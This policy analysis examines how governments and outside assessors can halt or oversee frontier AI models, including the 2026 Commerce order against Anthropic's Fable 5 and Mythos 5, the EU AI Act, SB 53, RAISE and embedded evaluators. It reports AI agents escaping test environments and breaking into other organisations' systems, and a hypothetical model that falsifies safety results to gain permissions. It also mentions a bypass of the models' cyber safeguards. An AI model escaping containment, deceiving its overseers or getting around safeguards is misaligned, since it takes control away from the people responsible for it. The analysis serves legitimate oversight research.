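The judge might well hesitate to shut the model down, as Walton did with the phone records. But Walton's order suggests a compromise. The company could keep the model and let a few staff test it, but could not let the model write research code or start training runs. The company could ask for exceptions one at a time. This would deal with most of the immediate danger and leave the company a reason to fix the rest.

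Deciding which models need permission would be awkward. A developer learns what a model can do by testing it, and testing is internal use, so the law would have to allow tests in a sealed environment before the developer has permission. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easier to apply, but it is a rougher guide to what the model can do.

Enforcement would also be harder than it was with the phone records. The NSA needed a court order to get data from the phone companies, while an AI developer already has the model and usually controls the computers that run it. If the developer's permission expired, that alone would not stop the model from running. The law would need a serious penalty and someone in a position to notice that the model was still running.

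The court would need something it could measure. Walton could count how many numbers on the alert list met the standard, and Bates could estimate how many domestic messages the NSA was collecting. There is no comparable way to measure whether a model is safe enough to help design its successor. A judge asked to weigh a small, disputed chance of disaster against a few months' lead over a rival would probably defer to the company's experts. It would be better to set conditions that an inspector can check, such as requiring the company to log everything the model does and to have a person approve each training run.

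The inspector would have to work from the raw logs. In the hypothetical case, the model wrote the summaries that staff relied on, so an honest company lawyer could mislead the court as the NSA's lawyer did in 2006. CTIVD's direct access to computer systems is a better precedent than the surveillance court's reliance on reports. The court's technical staff should also choose which logs to examine, whereas in 2011 the NSA drew and read the sample itself. Someone with access to the same evidence should argue for stopping the model, and the company should be able to appeal if the court has misunderstood how it works.

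Most Dutch cases involve a week's wait, which a developer could probably tolerate, although Anthropic's own review before giving staff access to Mythos took only 24 hours. Five months of deliberation while the model kept running would be far too long, because the company could use that time to build its next model.

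## A halt by secret letter: the Commerce Department and Anthropic, June 2026

One evening in June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter, and within hours the company had switched off its two newest frontier models for every customer in the world. No judge approved the government's decision to stop public access, and Congress had no part in it.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that officials had approved the release.

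Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get past some of those safeguards, and the administration learned of it. An official told Axios that the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when Anthropic did not (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

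The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only orally. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its older ones running.

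The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's first statement described a few minor, already known software flaws. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it reported that every other model the company tested, including one of its small, cheap ones, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The tests were run by the company under suspicion, but if they were sound, blocking Fable gave little protection, because an attacker could have used another model.

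Lutnick eased the order on 26 June by letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and withdrew the order four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing group, had tested the filter. Fable returned on 1 July.

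The withdrawal came with conditions that gave Commerce influence over future models as well as the two covered by the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments from Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised officials early access to future models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government testing.

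### Is-informed letters and deemed exports

US export rules cover civilian technology that a foreign army or spy service could also use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau usually controls a technology by publishing a rule. It can act faster and privately by sending one company an is-informed letter, which imposes a new licence requirement on certain exports without prior public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to block particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

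Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau demand a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

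An item can count as exported without leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the regulations treat that as an export to India, known as a "deemed export", because the engineer could take the knowledge home. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. Lutnick's letter applied the same idea to AI models, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve both a user in Beijing and an Indian student in Boston.

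### What Anthropic's own staff could still do

The order covered internal use, but its effect on staff depended on their nationality. A Canadian researcher on a work visa could no longer use either model without a licence, while an American colleague could lawfully keep using Mythos to write code, run experiments or help build its successor.

| Who | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's US staff | No licence needed | No licence needed |
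| Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable only |
| US customers | No licence needed, but Anthropic had cut them off | Approved organisations could get Mythos back |
| Foreign customers | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed, except for approved organisations' foreign staff using Mythos |

Anthropic did not explain in either of its June statements how its teams worked under these limits. The restriction may have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The 26 June letter largely removed that obstacle by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos.

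Export law fits these foreign employees better than it fits customers. Some of them work directly with the model's weights, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that giving a foreign employee the weights probably releases controlled technology. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the letter, companies might need licences whenever foreign staff develop or maintain AI infrastructure.

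That could disrupt research at any American developer that relies on foreign talent, but it wouldn't give an overseer the power to stop a dangerous internal use. The company in the earlier hypothetical could assign the work to US citizens, and a model that runs experiments by itself need not involve a foreign national. The order also named only two models, so it would not have covered the unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily by August.

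### Is answering a prompt an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser, thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework, unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The order's weakest part was the claim that using a model over the internet amounts to exporting it.

A customer types a question and gets an answer, but doesn't receive the weights or source code. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because such access reveals nothing. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that foreigners could use software remotely without an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access and would be largely unnecessary if the bureau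 already had that power.

The government could reply that access to a model eventually lets users obtain the technology behind it. In "distillation", a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A determined engineer can reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from deemed exports.

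Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for Commerce. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, so an answer explaining how to build such a tool might itself be an export. This argument would justify restricting dangerous answers, but it fits the June letter poorly. The letter covered the models as a whole, including any help they gave a foreign customer with a spreadsheet, and didn't identify the controlled items that the models might help someone make.

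The military-intelligence rule has a similar problem, because it covers military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, while the order also applied to Canadians and Norwegians. According to Freifeld, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach such users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for that warning, given the models' reported hacking ability, but no precedent for a worldwide ban on those grounds. Commerce could argue that a narrower ban would be easy to evade, since a Chinese officer can open an account through a third country. That is a fair point about customers whose identity nobody has checked, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom the company knew, had to lose access too.

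Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology to control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House hearing in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was necessary (S&P Global (2026)). The Act partly supports him, because it lists informing a company that it needs a licence as an example of an interim control. But the four members had asked about an earlier step, how these models came to count as an emerging technology.

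Another objection is that a model's answers are protected information. The main US sanctions law bars the President from restricting "informational materials" such as books and films, and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify. Lutnick avoided that limit by relying on the export control law, which doesn't contain it. The export regulations exempt software already in wide circulation, and Anthropic might have used this exemption. The government would answer that Anthropic had sold access to Fable but never published the model itself.

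No court has publicly settled any of this. The challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable. It sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. That was a sensible argument because the Act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a challenger does best by arguing that Commerce had no power to issue the order.

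A week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the order. No ruling in the case had surfaced by early December. The government could argue that the withdrawal left nothing to decide, and Legion could reply that Lutnick had kept the option of issuing another order. An 18-day halt can easily end before a judge considers whether it was legal.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which took a gentler approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary system in which developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Agencies would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the system covered. The order said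 that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing.

OpenAI was the next company to have a major model ready. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, initially released it only to a small group of partners. The law firm Steptoe reported that about 20 organisations, all approved by the White House, had access to the most powerful version, and that there was no public list and no way to apply. OpenAI objected to this arrangement becoming "the long-term default". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

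Commerce didn't need to send OpenAI a letter, because the company had just watched a rival lose its two best products overnight and its executives could guess what might happen if they refused. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would compel the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

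Officials reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many of its details remained confidential. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it.

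The executive order describes a review that takes place before a developer shares a model with outside partners, so a model that a company keeps for its own use doesn't go through it. Strict enforcement could give developers another reason to keep their best models internal, where no 30-day review would delay them.

### Emergency measure or licensing without a law?

The order was easiest to justify on its first day. Officials had a warning from a credible company with money invested in Anthropic. The model had been public for three days, and a very large number of people could use it. Ordinary rulemaking would have taken months, and if the warning was right, each day of delay gave attackers more time. Even the Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

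The rest of the 18 days is harder to defend, partly because nobody outside the talks could tell what would end the halt. The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. By the end, the visible changes were a new filter and a set of promises from Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", wording an official would use to describe a licence.

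The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system that no law authorises. It worries that a President could secretly demand changes to what a model says, or give political allies early access, though it doesn't show that either has happened. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Lutnick could have reduced that suspicion by publishing his reasons and the standard he applied. Instead, the public learned the terms of the order from leaks and the company.

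Both readings can be partly true. Officials may have sincerely feared a cyberattack in June and later found the threat of another letter a convenient way to control releases. That shift is easy when an emergency power has no time limit or published standard.

Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken much the same position in an essay days earlier, which suggests that the statement was not only a reaction to being restrained. He had also called for assessment by third parties and protection against political favouritism. Both the essay and the statement dealt with deploying models, leaving open what officials should do about a model that stays inside the company.

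### A halt with no independent check

Kessler told the House that the bureau relied on risk assessments from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The same department therefore assessed the danger, imposed the ban, negotiated the terms for lifting it and judged whether Anthropic had met them. The company could apply to the department for a licence or sue.

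A cleared overseer with Amazon's report and access to Fable and several rival models could have tested the central claim fairly quickly by checking whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic ran a similar comparison itself within 18 days. Secrecy need not have prevented an independent comparison, because the overseer could have reported privately to a court or a congressional committee. The four House members had offered to hear Commerce's answers in a classified session.

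The overseer might also have recommended a narrower order. If the danger lay in Fable's answers about software flaws, Commerce could have told Anthropic to block those answers for every user and leave the rest of the model running, which is roughly what the new filter did. The ban by nationality covered foreigners with harmless requests, such as a nurse asking about a rota, and nothing in the letter itself stopped an American criminal from using the bypass. The ban also hurt people trying to prevent attacks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that blunt restrictions could slow the repair of software flaws and split up security teams that depend on foreign staff.

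All of this is compatible with the speed of the June letter. Under a rule like the Dutch one for urgent operations, which TIB reviews afterwards, a Commerce Secretary could stop a model on a Friday evening but would have to justify the order to an independent body within days. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick's letter was to remain in force until the bureau sent another one, so the order would have continued indefinitely if his department had done nothing.

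## Laws already in force: the European Union, California and New York

Lutnick stopped Fable and Mythos with rules Congress had written for exports. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws about frontier models, though New York's doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. All three deal in some way with models that a company uses only internally, but none clearly lets an official order the company to stop using one.

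### What the European Commission can do

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and most of them have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how.

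The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, but it prefers to start with an informal technical discussion, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If that isn't enough, it can demand documents and information. If those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model with the help of outside experts and demand access to the model and its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the market. The last of these powers, set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, is the closest to a halt order.

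The Commission can fine a developer that ignores one of these measures, even though they are worded as requests in the Act. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model. The developer can respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

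The Act also created something like a cleared overseer. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* has 60 independent experts, mostly academics, who have signed confidentiality declarations. They can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. They are much better placed than Senator Rockefeller was to judge technical evidence, but they can only advise. The Office that would act on their advice is small. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

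### A model that never reaches the market

The duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. A developer that uses its model only internally therefore appears to have none of these duties.

However, the Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which is a model combined with the software and tools that let it do things. A developer can bring a system under the Act by putting it "into service", including for its own use. According to a passage from the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service.

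Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, finds this the more persuasive route to covering internal models. A model can't do much research for a company until engineers connect it to code, data and computers, and by then it is part of a system. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would, strangely, cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

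The same recital exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, so long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and the European Commission's 2024 guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, accordingly limits the exemption to models without systemic risk. The recital also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, and the Act's binding definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. A company could argue that this exclusion covers its unreleased model.

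Recitals and official guidance cannot settle the question. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The Act may also not cover a model that engineers in San Francisco use on American computers, because it defines putting a system into service by reference to use in the EU. Pistillo identifies two provisions that could extend its reach, one covering users located in the EU and the other covering output used there. A company might come within them if its staff in Dublin used an internal coding agent or received the agent's research results from California. But these provisions concern systems, and applying the duties for models with systemic risk would require a further argument.

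The law is clearer for a model that a company uses internally and later sells in Europe. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for testing before the first sale and for risk management throughout the model's life. The Commission could reasonably ask how such a model behaved during the months the company used it internally.

### The research exemption

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". AI companies call much of their internal work research, so a broad reading would exempt most of what a cleared overseer would want to inspect.

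Pistillo argues for a narrow reading because the word "sole" suggests that the exemption doesn't cover a model that also reviews contracts or writes code for products. The preamble also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which comes under the Act once a company puts the system into service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant.

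By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, as well as many models that researchers build to learn how neural networks work. It wouldn't cover a model that a company uses to design its next commercial model. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion.

The analogy with chemicals is sensible but not compelling. Pistillo notes that scientific research is a much broader category in the EU's data protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work, and a company's lawyers would surely prefer that comparison. He also leaves open whether a research system might qualify for the exemption even if its model was built for general use.

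Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Kwon and Casper think this covers only what happens before any use, internal or external. On their reading, a company couldn't rely on the exclusion once staff were using the model for everyday work. It is much harder to say whether the exclusion covers a test in a sealed environment, and the Commission's first big inquiry concerns tests.

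### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission used its new powers within a month. On 1 September it announced that it had asked more than 30 companies for information, a step that can precede a formal investigation (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)).

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about a more specific problem. During tests that summer, AI agents from both companies had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. One of OpenAI's had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and one of Anthropic's had reached three organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the question was whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is testing them. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026),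 the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, said publicly that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these might open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

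Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies had assessed their risks badly during internal research. That argument seems stronger for models that the companies later sold in Europe, since the duty to manage risk covers a model's whole life. For a model that they never meant to sell, the Commission would first have to show that it counts as having been placed on the market.

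The inquiry will also test how much the Commission can learn about internal use. Developers must notify it within two weeks of meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of knowing that a model will meet it. The reason, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that companies plan large training runs and reserve computing power well in advance. The Commission could therefore, in principle, hear about a model before it exists. But a developer that thinks the Act doesn't cover an internal model may also think it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

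The Code of Practice fills part of this gap for companies that have signed it. They must report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, even if they never release the model. When they release one, they must describe how they use it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Kwon and Casper think that for a purely internal model, apart from incident reports, the Commission would see little more than a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. Maheshwari and colleagues interpret the Code more broadly, as requiring reports on the risks of internal use.

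### California: a confidential summary every three months

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, explicitly addresses internal use. Since January 2026 it has applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its assessments before it releases a model or uses one "extensively" inside the company. The law doesn't define "extensively", and Kwon and Casper point out that it could mean how long staff use a model, how much they use it or how far they rely on its results. A model can also go gradually from experiment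 to everyday tool without anyone making a decision that would trigger the review.

The developer must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need the information, which makes those staff cleared overseers of a sort. The office or the state's Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That permission appears in the section on incident reports, so it is less certain to cover the summaries.

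The law requires companies to give these readers only summaries, not test data or logs, and gives the state no independent way to check them. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company may not have had to disclose any of the changes if it judged each one to be minor.

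The law is stricter about accidents. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

This nearly describes the falsification in the earlier hypothetical, so the company might well have to report it. But its leaders think the danger is small, and they could argue that the falsification didn't materially increase the risk of catastrophe, which under SB 53 means something like more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Even if they did report it, the state could not order them to stop.

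The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own published framework. The last of these makes SB 53 work a little like a halt order, because a company that committed in its framework to stop using any model that falsifies safety results would break the law if its staff kept using such a model. But the company writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also unlikely to stop a company that could afford to lose a government contract worth a hundred times as much.

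### New York: faster reports and a register

New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025 that would have barred large developers from deploying frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text much closer to California's.

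New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires developers to describe how they manage risk from internal use, review their assessments before using a model "extensively", and submit confidential quarterly summaries. Neither law defines "extensively". In New York, the summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share reports with other government bodies, including the Attorney General. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both laws require a report within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Unlike SB 53, RAISE doesn't protect whistleblowers.

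The New York law's most useful addition is a register of large developers. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement with the new office, and it must renew the statement every two years. Officials in California have to work out which companies their law covers. New York's officials can learn from the register whom to ask, but not which internal models those companies have. The law also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a company that did all its internal work elsewhere could argue that the law does not cover that work.

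Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, no official can order a company to stop using a model internally.

| Law | Covers a purely internal model? | What the authority hears | Power to stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Notice of models with systemic risk; incidents, under the Code of Practice; anything the Commission demands, if the Act applies | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the market; no express power over internal use |
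| SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Quarterly summaries; incidents within 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, for large developers with a link to New York | Registration; quarterly summaries; incidents within 72 hours | None |

### Off the market but still in use

If the Commission made a developer withdraw a model, the developer would have to stop offering it in Europe, but its own engineers could keep using it, as with the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. They might work faster, because the computers that had served European customers would be free for research.

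Kwon and Casper trace this gap to the way governments regulate ordinary products, which assumes that the danger begins when customers start using them. That works for a faulty toaster, which can be made harmless by withdrawing it from sale, but a model that helps to build other models can do damage even if no customer ever uses it.

Article 93 gives the Commission two less direct ways to restrict internal use. If an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can ask for "mitigation measures", a term broad enough to include taking away a model's permission to start training runs. It can also open a formal dialogue with the developer and make any promises to reduce the risk legally binding. A company that promised to keep a model away from its research code would then risk a fine for breaking that promise. Both routes are available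 only if the Act covers the model. A developer would also point out that the article mentions stopping sales but not stopping internal use.

Relying on market power could still work because AI companies need sales revenue. It helps pay for the computing power that internal research uses, and the investors who provide the rest of the money want to see customers. Anthropic responded to the June order within 18 days with a new filter and several promises. A threat to close the whole EU market could well persuade a company to restrict an internal model too, even if the Commission had no power to order that directly.

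This is a serious argument, especially when a company sells the same model it uses for research. But in June the government was concerned about a flaw in the product, and fixing it was the quickest way to start selling again. Giving up its best research model could hurt a company more than losing a year of European sales.

The pressure is weakest when the company has never sold the model, because there is nothing to withdraw. Article 93 refers to withdrawing "the model", and a court would probably not let the Commission ban one of the company's other products, if it was safe, to punish the misuse of this one. Fines don't have this limitation, since they depend on the company's total turnover. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion if the Commission could show that the Act covered its internal model.

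It would also have to do so quickly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and by early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Anthropic had used Mythos internally for only about six weeks before announcing it.

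## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Six weeks is too short for most official inquiries, but an assessor already working inside the company could learn a lot in that time. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were letting in outside evaluators. These evaluators are the closest thing yet to cleared overseers of internal AI work, although the companies chose them and had to agree to every term.

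### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluation group. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

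Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this in September, and compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice and fine it for refusing, whereas METR can do neither. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No", partly because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had, and also doubted METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and a financial auditor with ties that close might have to withdraw.

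OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

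Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for models that try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. The team will look during internal use as well as training and testing. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in.

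Transluce has a narrower job. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. In the earlier hypothetical, a team with that job might discover that the safety results were false but never learn that managers had relied on them to give the model more permissions.

### After the assessor finds something

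Assessors at either company can tell its leaders about a problem and publish a report later. None of the agreements is known to let them pause work, take confidential evidence to a regulator, or warn the public immediately.

OpenAI's protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods", a term from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually gives its maker time to fix it before making the flaw public. This pressures the maker because the finder normally publishes at the deadline whether or not the flaw is fixed. A short, fixed period could put the same pressure on a company with a dangerous internal model, but not if the company could keep extending it.

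OpenAI can end an assessor's access without expelling the assessor, by letting the pilot expire. If the pilots began when the assessors announced them, Transluce's will finish around the end of December and Apollo's in mid-March. Anthropic has described its arrangement with METR as ongoing, but it gave METR access voluntarily and no law would stop it from withdrawing it.

An assessor can at least make its departure awkward for the company. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which the four participating companies had a "silent exit option", presumably meaning that one could withdraw without METR announcing it. Apollo negotiated better terms with OpenAI, which agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI kept Apollo away from an important model, Apollo could probably disclose the restriction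 even if it couldn't describe the model.

### What Anthropic cut from METR's report

METR's first big report after the October announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can remove without a veto. The report came out on 5 November and found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI to do the research caused most of the acceleration.

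For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR share its highest-level conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, which made it especially important for readers to see.

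Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. She wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that secrecy from competitors was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

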